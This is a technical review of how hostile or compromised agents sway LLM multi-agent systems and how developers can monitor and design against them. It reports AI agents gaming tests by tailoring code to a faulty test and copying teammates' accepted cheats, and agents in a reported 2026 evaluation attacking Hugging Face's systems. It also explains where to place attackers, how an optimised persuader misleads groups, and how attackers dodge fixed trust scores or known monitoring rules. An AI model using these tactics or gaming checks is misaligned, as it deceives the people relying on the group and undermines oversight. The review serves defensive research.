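Llama 3.1 agents gave up the weak letter with no committed agents, while Llama 2 agents gave up the strong letter only when two thirds of the group was committed to the other. For comparison, Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of 25% from an experiment with people. The percentages are rough, because one agent in 24 is about 4% of the group and each figure comes from ten runs or fewer. For three of the models, the minority had to succeed within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have won with more time. All four models are now old, but the differences between them are large enough to suggest that no single percentage will apply to every group.

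The critical mass also depends on which two conventions are competing. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice of several words for emotions. In large simulated populations using a DeepSeek model, a minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%.

An attacker might need fewer agents if it moves the group through an intermediate convention. Suppose replacing A with B takes 50% of the group, replacing A with C takes 15%, and replacing C with B takes 20%. The same 20% could promote C first and then B. Flint and colleagues found some routes that didn't need a majority, and others that achieved changes no committed group could make directly. But fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step had a lower combined critical mass than the direct change. The simulations also removed each defeated convention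 from the options, which may have made the second step easier.

### The effect of group size

A percentage measured in a group of 24 may not hold in a larger one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups with no committed agents, using eleven pairs of words. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word given each possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly.

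The larger the group, the more reliably it settled on the same word. For one word pair with GPT-4o, the strong word won 60% of the time with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

In a small group, a few chance choices near the start can decide the outcome, so an ordinary agent may determine the result. In a large enough group, these choices average out and the outcome depends on the model's tendencies. An attacker would then need enough committed agents to overcome those tendencies.

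A single agent's preference doesn't always predict the group's. For one word pair, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. *Indirect tipping* reports that the critical mass can also rise or fall as the group grows before levelling off, so a developer should measure it in groups close to the size they plan to run.

### Where to put the committed agents

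In all these convention experiments, any agent could interact with any other, so no agent had a better position. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the recorded choice probabilities into networks of 10,000 agents. They placed the committed agents in the best-connected, random or least-connected positions. The table shows the median critical mass across models, word pairs and directions of change.

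| Network | Best connected | Random | Least connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hubs | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Weak hubs | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

Moving a group never took more committed agents when they were in the best-connected positions than when they were placed at random, and random placement never took more than using the least-connected positions. In a group with strong hubs, an attacker would typically need about 260 agents at the hubs or 1,600 placed at random.

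Most of this difference seems to come from how often the agents interact. An agent's share of the interactions in the simulation is proportional to its number of links. In the network with strong hubs, the best-connected 2.5% of agents average about 55 links, compared with 8.6 for all agents, so they fill about 16% of the places in interactions. A random 16% of agents fill the same share, and the least-connected 35%, which have four or five links each, fill roughly that share too. The typical critical mass is therefore much the same in all three cases if we measure it by share of interactions instead of number of agents.

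The values behind these medians vary widely. For some word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn the convention that Llama agents favoured less. In 27 other cases, at least 95% of the population had to be committed.

The effect of the network itself also varied by model. With random placement, overturning the strong convention in Phi-4 groups typically took 29% of agents when everyone could interact, but 13% when each agent had four links. In Llama groups, it typically took 24% when everyone could interact and 31% with four links each. A test in which everyone can interact may therefore make a group look safer or more vulnerable than it will be on its actual network.

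Baumann and Starnini point out that simulations like these assume an agent's response doesn't depend on its position. This assumption is reasonable here because agents met one partner at a time and remembered only five interactions, but it would be less reasonable for agents that see many contacts' views at once.

### Spreading the agents out

Passaro and colleagues ranked positions by their number of links and did not consider whether the chosen agents had overlapping audiences. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) compared choosing agents by their number of links with a method that spreads them across communities. The agents, mostly running on GPT-4.1-mini, wrote posts and updated their opinions after reading others' posts. Two, four or six manipulators tried to increase polarisation, defined as the variance of opinions across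 the network.

The community-based method favours large communities without a strong shared view. It alternates between communities with opposite leanings where possible, and picks agents who have many readers and share their community's leaning. On networks from Reddit and Twitter, it increased polarisation more than choosing manipulators at random, by number of readers or by betweenness centrality. Adding manipulators made polarisation rise faster and reach a higher level.

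Besides reaching different audiences, the method may have worked because it deliberately puts manipulators on both sides, and variance is greatest when opinions are split between two extremes. Choosing manipulators by number of readers could put most of them on one side, which might move the whole network towards one view without polarising it. The study therefore doesn't show that spreading agents out is the best way to make a group agree.

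Manipulators that never changed their opinions had much more effect than those that other agents could persuade. But the stubborn manipulators also posted at the maximum rate, while the others had a smaller increase in posting rate, which may partly explain the difference.

Clearer evidence that choosing agents by centrality alone can produce a poor set comes from a different kind of system, decentralised federated learning. There, devices train a shared model by exchanging parameters with their neighbours and averaging them, and they don't send messages in words. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, placed hostile devices in such networks and measured how accurately the honest devices could then classify images.

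In networks of 25 devices linked by physical distance, with a fifth of them hostile, accuracy fell to 34.3% when the hostile devices had the highest eigenvector centrality, 21.4% when they were placed at random, and 20.6% when they were spread out so that their neighbourhoods overlapped as little as possible. Compared with random positions, central ones were much worse for the attacker and spread-out ones only slightly better. Central positions probably did worse because the most central devices were close together and affected many of the same neighbours.

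Centrality worked better in sparse networks with hubs, where it produced the lowest accuracy, 19.3%. It was also the best method in a ten-device network with one hostile device, whose audience could not overlap with another attacker's. Centrality became less effective as the number of hostile devices grew.

These figures don't apply to language models, which don't average parameters when they talk, but central agents in any network can have neighbours in common. The experiment by Passaro and colleagues is worth repeating with hubs that share few neighbours. If the critical mass is mainly a share of interactions, choosing hubs this way should make little difference.

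## How much a single planted agent can change

An attacker may be unable to take over enough agents to form a critical mass. In a small group, one agent may be enough, depending on its position in the group and how readily the others change their views.

### What the attacker can do

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* studies a deliberately limited attacker, a single hostile agent in the group that defends a wrong answer in every round. It can change the outcome only by persuading other agents. It can write anything to the agents it is linked to, but only in its turn and in the usual format. It can't change the links, rewrite another agent's instructions or see the shape of the whole network, and its model is about as capable as the others'.

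This rules out prompt injection, in which a message contains text that the receiving agent mistakes for an instruction. A filter for injected instructions would therefore not flag the attacker's messages.

### If the other agents are fully open

The paper uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In this model, if the honest agents have no attachment to their first opinions, a single attacker that never changes its opinion eventually wins over every agent its messages can reach, directly or through others. This happens even if the honest agents are a large majority and trust the attacker only a little, because their first opinions fade as they average them together, while the attacker repeats its own at full strength every round.

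Trust and position still affect how long this takes. Suppose the honest agents all agree, and each keeps half the weight on its own opinion and gives the attacker a fifth of the rest. The gap between them and the attacker then shrinks by 10% a round, so it takes about seven rounds to halve. If the attacker is the hub of a star, the others hear only the attacker, so the gap halves every round. Many debates between language models last only a few rounds, which protects a fully connected group much more than a star.

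### If they keep some of their first view

With some attachment, the attacker's share of the outcome has a limit. It depends on the *peer pull*, $\psi$, which is the share of an honest agent's settled opinion that comes from other agents and not from its own first opinion. In the notation used earlier,

$$\psi = \frac{s_i(1-M_{ii})}{1-s_iM_{ii}},$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's susceptibility and $M_{ii}$ is the weight it puts on its own current opinion. The tester in the release team had a susceptibility of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 on itself, so its peer pull is $0.4/0.6$, or about 0.67.

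The attacker's share, $r$, is the weight of its opinion in the average of all $N$ final opinions. If $w$ is the attention weight that an honest agent gives the attacker when it also hears others, then

$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi,$$

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{w\psi}{1-\psi(1-w)},$$

$$r_{\text{leaf}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w\psi\,\big(1+(N-2)\psi\big)}{N\big(1-\psi^2(1-w)\big)}.$$

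The $1/N$ in each formula comes from the attacker's own opinion, which counts towards the average. One example is a group of six with a peer pull of 0.6 and an attention weight of 0.2, the weight the attacker gets if an agent listens equally to five others.

- At the hub, the attacker is the only agent the leaves hear, so it supplies 60% of each leaf's final opinion. Its share is $(1 + 5 \times 0.6)/6 = 0.67$. Attention doesn't appear in the formula because the hub has no competitors.
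- In a fully connected group, honest agents hear the attacker directly and also hear one another, after the attacker has moved them. Its opinion makes up $0.2/(1-0.6\times0.8) = 38\%$ of what they hear, and so 23% of what each ends up thinking. Its share is 0.36.
- On a leaf, the attacker reaches the others only through the hub. It supplies 17% of the hub's opinion and 10% of each other leaf's, for a share of 0.26.

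Position matters even more if we leave out the attacker's own opinion. The attacker's average weight among the five honest agents is 60% when it is the hub, 23% in the fully connected group and 11% when it is a leaf.

Adding honest agents helps only if they draw attention away from the attacker, as the next table shows for the same peer pull.

| Group | Hub | Fully connected | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
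| 6 agents, attention weight 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 100 agents, equal attention | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 agents, attention weight still 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

When agents divide their attention equally, the attacker's share falls towards zero as the group grows, unless the attacker is at the hub, where its share never drops below the peer pull. An attacker that holds a fifth of everyone's attention, perhaps because it argues better, keeps a substantial share in a group of any size.

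According to the formulas, a hub in a group of six needs a peer pull above 0.4 to have more than half the influence. At a peer pull of 0.6, an attacker in a fully connected group needs 44% of the others' attention to have that much, and a leaf needs 97% of the hub's attention.

### Tests in each position

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested these predictions with six language models on 100 everyday reasoning questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 from ToolBench, where agents must choose the right software tool for a request. Groups of four, six or eight agents, one of them hostile, talked for ten rounds. An attack succeeded on an honest agent if the agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. The test counted only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker.

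The table gives success rates in groups of six, averaged over both sets of questions and four combinations of personality traits for the honest agents.

| Model | Attacker at hub | Fully connected | Attacker on leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3 235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
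| MiniMax M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |
| All six | 65% | 33% | 24% |

The positions rank in the predicted order for every model. The overall averages are also close to the shares of 0.67, 0.36 and 0.26 in the worked example, but this is a coincidence. The example's peer pull was not estimated from these groups, and its figures are shares of the average opinion, not percentages of agents that switch.

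GPT-5 mini looks robust in a fully connected group but vulnerable in a star network with a hostile hub. A model that resists one lying agent among several honest ones may still accept the lies when that agent is its only source. A good result in an open debate is therefore weak evidence that the same model is safe under a central coordinator.

The averaging model wrongly implies that making honest agents more agreeable always helps the attacker. When the attacker was at the hub, making GPT-OSS agents highly agreeable raised the attacker's success rate from 21% to 95%. In fully connected groups, the same change lowered it from 14% to 5%, and GPT-5 mini showed the same reversal. In these groups, the agreeable agents probably followed the honest majority instead of averaging everyone's views. Whether such agents help the attacker depends on which other agents they can hear.

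The Friedkin–Johnsen model nevertheless fitted the discussions well overall. When fitted to all ten rounds, it explained 85–98% of the variation in the agents' stated probabilities, depending on the language model and task. When fitted only up to round seven, it explained 77–97% of the variation in rounds eight to ten. But opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round seven might also have predicted those rounds well.

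In one run, an attacker on a leaf changed the whole group's choice. The group had to choose a tool for sending a text message, and all five honest agents began with the right one, SMS_v2. The attacker argued for petFood. The hub switched after one round and the other honest agents after two, and they all stayed with petFood to the end. The other leaves never read the attacker's messages, so in a log they would appear to follow the hub. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) introduces a testbed for separating direct persuasion from amplification by peers.

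Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally lowered the attacker's success rate, but it helped least when the attacker was at the hub. Making agents trust unreliable colleagues less generally helped too, but if the trust scores stayed fixed once set, an attacker could defeat them by answering correctly while the system was setting them.

### More persuasive attackers and more capable groups

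The attackers in those experiments followed a prompt. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, tested an attacker whose messages had been optimised to persuade. The attacker joined three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B for three rounds of debate about questions from MMLU-Pro, and the honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%. An attacker running on the same model without the optimisation lowered it only to 61%, so the optimisation accounted for most of the drop.

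Ju and colleagues reran earlier attacks in the same setting for comparison. A method that Kraidia and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026 lowered accuracy to 56%, and the strongest earlier attack lowered it to 43%. The optimised attacker ran on a model with 4 billion parameters, less than half the size of the models behind the agents it misled. More capable models were more persuasive when the attackers only followed prompts, but a small specialised model can evidently be more persuasive than its size suggests.

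This attacker had advantages that the one in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* lacked. It knew the network and the honest agents' instructions, and one of the three honest agents had a prompt that made it suggestible. Rewording the honest agents' instructions made little difference, but training the agents on examples of the attack raised their accuracy under attack substantially, back to 69%.

Ju and colleagues also ran a game in which agents try to gather at one position on a line and an attacker tries to stop them. The agents reached agreement in 46% of games without the attacker and 14% with it. The attack worked best when the attacker was linked to every honest agent. It failed when the attacker was linked to only one, either at the end of a chain or on a leaf whose hub was stubborn. A stubborn honest agent can therefore block an attacker if it is the attacker's only route to the others.

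Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *MADBench*. Five GPT-4o agents answered questions, read one another's answers once and revised their own, and an orchestrator then wrote the group's answer. One compromised agent among the five turned 8–15% of the group's correct answers into wrong ones, depending on its instructions, or about four to eight questions out of just over 50. Some answers would probably have changed in a rerun with no attacker, so the true effect could be even smaller.

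Even three colluding debaters out of five changed only 28% of correct answers. They changed 7% when all the agents ran on GPT-5 and 3% when all ran on GPT-6 Astra. At most 3.3% of honest agents that started with the right answer gave it up in any of the arrangements tested. The colluding agents seem to have influenced mainly the orchestrator, which read three matching wrong answers and two right ones.

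A compromised orchestrator changed 100% of the correct answers by ignoring the debate and returning wrong ones. This shows that an agent with formal control over the result can do far more damage than one that has to convince others, though it is hardly a test of persuasion.

Differences in setup can explain why these findings seem to conflict. The groups that did badly mostly ran on small models, faced an attacker optimised for persuasion, or heard only the attacker. The groups in *MADBench* had capable models, several honest agents and an attacker that followed a simple prompt. No experiment here tested an optimised attacker against the newest models, so the 3% for GPT-6 Astra may understate the risk.

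An agent that makes the decision alone can be easier to mislead. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) had a judge choose between a truthful answer and a forcefully argued falsehood. Even models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could persuade the judge to choose the falsehood, often with high confidence. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader received misleading advice. Whether it accepted the wrong solution depended on the wording of the leader's instructions, the task, and the number and order of the agents.

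Reasoning models may be harder to persuade but also more dangerous as attackers. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that they held on to their initial beliefs more firmly than other models, but became much more persuasive when other agents could read their reasoning.

### Stubbornness without hostile intent

An agent can have this kind of influence without being hostile. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three models examine photographs of plants and debate their diagnoses. Grok 4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning for 324 of its own changes. Qwen-VL cited GPT-4.1's reasoning for 882, so stubbornness wasn't the only source of influence. These counts rely on the models' own explanations of why they changed their verdicts, which may be inaccurate.

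### The copied shortcut

An agent can also spread bad behaviour by doing its job badly where other agents can see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports that 94% of coding agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The study consisted of 17 experiments, mostly using GPT-5.6 Luna.

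Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, and teammates could read the code and its label in a shared record.

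The comparison of 94% with 4% overstates the effect of the teammate. The first cheats in those teams arose naturally, so the agents that saw one may have had problems that were more tempting to cheat on. Vaid also ran experiments that controlled what was in the record, and the effect was still very large. Adding one accepted cheat to the file raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

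The system's own rules were part of the cause. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents with an empty record and without that sentence in their instructions cheated in 4 of 68. The developer's wording can therefore start the cheating before any agent has set an example.

Copying also depended on whether the cheat was labeled as accepted. It fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. The cheat's source made less difference. All 84 agents copied a cheat attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when the record presented it as their own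 earlier attempt. Most of the influence seems to have come from the code and its acceptance, and relatively little from its attribution to a teammate.

Other agents could weaken the effect by speaking up early. When the record had no labels, an honest agent's warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

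Agents could also keep cheating after the example was gone. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%).

The closest test of a single planted agent used networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and no submission had a label. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating among the other 191 agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

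The planted agent can't have caused all of this. At most six of the 191 agents, or 3%, could see its code, so most of the first 11% must have started cheating for another reason. One reason may be seeing honest colleagues fail, because that raised cheating from zero to 14% in a separate experiment. On a second problem, no agent cheated in any round despite the planted cheater. Cheating clearly passed between neighbours on the first problem, but measuring how much cheating one agent added would require a comparison with identical networks without it.

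Susceptibility also varied by model, but the order differed between studies. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52–85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 did so less than 1% of the time. The studies used different cheats and models from different generations, so neither result supports a general ranking of developers.

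Hu and colleagues also tested whether a cheat survives after the agent that introduced it is gone. Each agent in a chain used the previous agent's code as a reference, and only the first saw the original cheater's work. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, where few honest solutions passed, cheating persisted in several chains. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one kind of cheat became much more common along the chains, and the justifications for it became more frequent and more persuasive.

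## Concentrating monitoring on influential agents

A developer can have software check every message for false claims, cheating or harmful content before other agents read it. But Giloni and colleagues estimate that checking every call to a model could triple a workflow's running time. Checking only some agents saves much of that time. Influential agents are the natural choice because their mistakes spread furthest, but a check is only useful if the agent is reasonably likely to do something wrong.

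### Which agent to check first

A simple rule is to multiply the chance that an agent will misbehave by the harm that would follow. The example below is a hypothetical team that writes reports for investors. An orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the report, a researcher reads web pages, and an editor corrects the wording.

| Agent | Chance of misbehaving | Harm if it does | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
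| Orchestrator | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Researcher | 5% | 60 | 3.0 |
| Editor | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |

The orchestrator is the most influential agent, but the researcher should be checked first. The researcher is more likely to go wrong because it reads pages that anyone could have written, including an attacker.

The order can change again if some problems are harder to catch than others. Suppose a check would catch 90% of the orchestrator's misbehaviour but only 20% of the researcher's, because a subtly misreported source looks much like an accurate one. The check would prevent 0.9 units of expected harm at the orchestrator and 0.6 at the researcher. If the checks also differ in cost, the developer can divide each figure by the cost of that check.

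The methods for measuring influence help fill in only the harm column, and only if they measure what a misbehaving agent could do. An agent's removal score doesn't measure this, because it shows how the group does without the agent. Estimating the chance of misbehaviour takes other evidence, such as what the agent reads, which model it runs on and how it has behaved before.

Some defences use importance alone. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) describes M-Guard, which ranks agents by their role and network position and has a supervising agent check the important ones more often. In the investment team, the orchestrator would probably rank first. The supervisor adds a risk because an attacker can target agents that act as defenders, as *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out.

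### Checking half the agents

Giloni and colleagues used CAIR's rankings of how much each agent affects the final output to decide where to put toxicity filters in nine workflows. They filtered the top-ranked half of the agents and compared the results with filtering every agent. When a filter found toxic text, it corrected the text in up to three rounds. The table shows how much running time the targeted filters saved and how the rate of non-toxic output changed.

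| Workflows | Running time saved | Change in non-toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 25.5% | +1.1% |
| Orchestrator | 17.9% | −13.2% |
| Router | 39.8% | −2.2% |
| Overall | 27.7% | −4.8% |

The overall saving is about what we would expect from halving the number of checks. If checking everything triples the running time, checks take up two thirds of that time, so halving them would save a third of it.

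The ranking seems to affect how much toxic output gets through more than how much time is saved. When Giloni and colleagues chose the agents by their reference ranking instead, they saved nearly as much time (26.5%), but non-toxic output fell by 11.1%. However, the experiment did not include a randomly chosen half, so it doesn't show how much better CAIR's choice was than chance.

Targeted checks did worst in the orchestrator workflows, even though CAIR always ranked the same agent first there as the reference ranking did. Identifying the most influential agent was evidently not enough to choose the right half of the agents to check. With so few workflows, some of the differences between the three types could also be due to chance, and the small improvement in sequential workflows probably is.

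Toxicity is also a fairly easy harm to check for, because a filter can often detect it from a single message. A filter would need much more information to detect a false but polite claim about a company's debts.

### Detectors that combine messages and links

Software can estimate which agents are likely to be compromised by looking at both what they write and which agents they write to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a detector that does this after every round of discussion:

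1. It converts each agent's messages into an embedding, and does the same for the messages sent along each link.
2. A graph neural network, which is a model designed for data about networks, updates each agent's embedding using those of the agents it hears from. A false claim can then look different depending on whether a neighbour made it first.
3. The network gives each agent a probability of being compromised.
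4. The detector cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so the others stop receiving their messages.

Wang and colleagues trained it on conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, where the researchers knew which agents were attackers. The attackers spread wrong answers, misused tools or had false information planted in their memories.

In one test, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 answered everyday questions in a star network. About 25% of the agents were wrong at the start. After three rounds with attackers present, 74% were wrong without the detector and 29% with it, so the detector prevented most of the increase.

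After training on groups of eight, it also worked in larger groups, reducing the share of agents that went wrong from 51% to 12% in a group of 65 and from 23% to 2% in a group of 80.

The detector did not always help. In all four kinds of network tested, attacks that misused tools in groups running on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 3 to 8 percentage points more often with the detector than without it. The models in these tests are now old, and a detector trained on GPT-4o-mini's messages may not recognise a newer model's subtler arguments.

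The detector identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy in groups whose agents had different roles. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. If accuracy means the share of agents classified correctly, a detector that flagged no agents would score 87.5% in a group of eight with one attacker.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that by the time their detector identifies an attacker, some other agents have already been compromised. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that dealt with the attackers but left these compromised agents alone. By the third round, attack success was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when the defence also dealt with the compromised agents. This fits Vaid's finding that coding agents often kept cheating after the example they had copied was gone.

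INFA-Guard therefore looks for attackers and converted agents separately. It replaces each attacker with a copy of an agent that seems honest, and has a language model remove harmful content from the converted agents' messages. It also uses the fact that an agent can only be converted by one it hears from. If a seemingly converted agent has no suspicious neighbours, the detector has either misclassified that agent or missed an attacker nearby.

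Zhou and colleagues compared the two detectors and five other defences on random networks. The table gives attack success rates after three rounds, first for GPT-4o-mini and then for Qwen3-235B.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (CommonsenseQA) | 59% / 79% | 32% / 26% | 23% / 13% |
| Misused tools | 68% / 14% | 13% / 7% | 2% / 4% |
| Poisoned memory | 38% / 44% | 18% / 13% | 6% / 9% |

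INFA-Guard beat G-Safeguard in eight of the ten combinations of model and test and tied with it in the other two. G-Safeguard still beat all five other defences in seven of the ten. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen3, those five barely helped, with attack success rates of 73% to 78%. These results support using network structure, although the researchers designed one of the competing defences.

Detectors can also miss some kinds of attack. G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples, so it may miss unfamiliar attacks. BlindGuard, a later detector, trains without labelled attacks to address this. Both summarise messages coarsely, and *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* warns that they may miss small harmful details, such as a private fact or an altered result. For example, changing one figure in a long financial report would barely affect its embedding.

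These detectors estimate how likely an agent is to be compromised, but not how much harm it could do. A developer could multiply that probability by a separate estimate of harm to get the priority score, then use slower, more thorough checks on the agents that score highest.

### Rankings that go out of date

An agent's influence depends on the task, so a single ranking for the whole system can point to the wrong agents. CAIR reduces this problem by keeping separate rankings for different types of request. In a small test on a workflow that suggests gifts, it matched ten new requests to the right types. But if a request is of a completely new type, CAIR still uses the nearest stored ranking, even if that ranking doesn't fit.

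Influence can also shift during a single task. In July 2026, agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside researchers investigated who had led the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

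One agent sent roughly 20% of the work assignments on the board on July 9, but only about 5% by July 11, when the attack grew rapidly. Other agents, not this one, became the primary coordinators of the attack. A developer who had ranked agents by the number of assignments they sent on July 9 would probably have put this agent first and could have missed the ones that mattered two days later.

METR identified eleven main coordinators of the attack. All of them had stopped running by early on July 12, and activity then fell sharply. This resembles an ablation, but many other agents stopped at the same time, so the fall doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and warn that these agents were often unreliable.

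An agent can send many assignments without having much influence. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced to the agent that was so active on July 9. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, points out that the published data can't show whether such assignments changed what agents did. A better test would compare agents that arrived at the same time and had the same remaining budget, where only some had received an assignment. Direct orders also don't seem to have been the main reason agents joined. In METR's data, only 25 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour were acting on a direct assignment from another agent.

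Graber instead describes three tiers: about a dozen agents that made the important discoveries, about a hundred that reproduced and packaged them, and about 700 that joined the attack. In this account, a few agents did lead the group, but largely by posting discoveries that others could use. Monitoring only the agents that gave the most orders could have missed some of these leaders.

Updating the ranking often would help with changes like these. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard reassess every agent after each round, and their tests include honest agents that attackers convert during the discussion. But those tests concern how likely an agent is to be compromised, so they don't show how often a developer would need to update a ranking of influence. An agent that becomes pivotal between updates could still do damage before the next one.

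### Many minor agents

A few leaders may also account for less of the expected harm than everyone else combined. Suppose one agent has a priority score of 3 and a hundred others have scores of 0.1 each. The others account for 10 of the 13 units of expected harm, so checking only the leader would miss 77% of it. Similarly, in the Bluesky analysis, about three quarters of the attribution for one topic went to accounts outside the most-followed tenth.

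Random checks can cover the minor agents without checking everything. If software checks each message with probability $q$, and the agents send $m$ harmful messages between them, the chance of checking at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

With a 10% rate of checking, this is 88% for 20 harmful messages and 99.5% for 50. It doesn't matter whether one agent sends them all or 50 agents send one each. Random checks are therefore well suited to finding behaviour that is spreading through a group, such as a copied cheat. They do little against an agent that needs only one message to cause serious harm, because that message has a 90% chance of getting through. A developer could check every message from the few agents that can do such harm and a random sample from the rest. (These figures assume that a check always recognises a harmful message.)

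### Agents that know the rule

An attacker that knows which agents are checked can compromise a different one. In the investment team, suppose an attacker can compromise any agent. If the developer always checks the researcher, the attacker would choose the orchestrator and cause 100 units of harm. If the developer always checks the orchestrator, the attacker would choose the researcher and cause 60 units.

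The developer can do better by choosing at random which agent to check. If there is time for only one check, and the orchestrator gets it with probability $q$ and the researcher otherwise, an attack through the orchestrator does $100(1-q)$ units of expected harm and one through the researcher does $60q$. These are equal at $q = 0.625$, which limits the expected harm to 37.5 through either agent. The editor needs no checks, because it could do only 10 units of harm. Against this attacker, the most influential agent should get the most checks, but not all of them. The calculation ignores the original chances of misbehaviour because the attacker now decides which agent misbehaves.

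A hostile agent can also avoid checks by getting a more trusted agent to repeat its claims. In the earlier example of the text-messaging tool, the attacker persuaded the group through the hub. A check on the hub's messages could have caught the wrong recommendation, but the hub would have looked like the source of it.

Checking the messages that influential agents receive, as well as those they send, would make this harder. In a star, the hub receives all the leaves' messages, so the developer could compare what came in with what went out. In other networks, the source may be several steps away. *PropGuard* (2026) describes a defence that traces harmful influence back through the network and acts at its source, while trying to leave useful messages alone. The defence could find a hostile agent that would rank low on any measure of direct influence.

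## Designing groups that no single agent can capture

Monitoring can miss a hostile agent or find it too late. A developer can limit the damage in advance by building the group so that no agent can decide the outcome alone. The main ways of doing this all have drawbacks, such as slower agreement or less use of the most knowledgeable agents.

### Random failure and targeted attack

Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), compared two kinds of network with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had a similar number of links, while in the other, a few hubs had very many. They removed nodes at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest route between the remaining nodes.

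Removing a random 5% of nodes from the network with hubs made no difference, because a random choice rarely hits a hub. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled the length of the average route, and at about 18% the network broke into small pieces. The even network broke up at about 28%, almost regardless of how the nodes were chosen. A map of the internet was more fragile than either. Removing its best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the length of the average route, and it broke up at about 3%.

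The difference between random and targeted attacks also holds for agents that persuade. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, a committed minority typically had to be 2.6% of the agents when placed at a network's hubs, or 16% when placed at random. A developer would probably notice if a hub were removed, because it would stop passing messages. But a captured hub keeps every route open, so the attacker's claims can spread without changing route lengths.

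Giving every agent the same number of links also protects less against persuasion. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, a single attacker in fully connected groups, where all agents have equal links, still persuaded 33% of honest agents on average. Equal links also don't help if an orchestrator writes the final answer alone, because it can ignore the discussion. Taking a vote of the agents' own answers removes that power if ordinary software counts the votes.

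### More agents and firmer opinions

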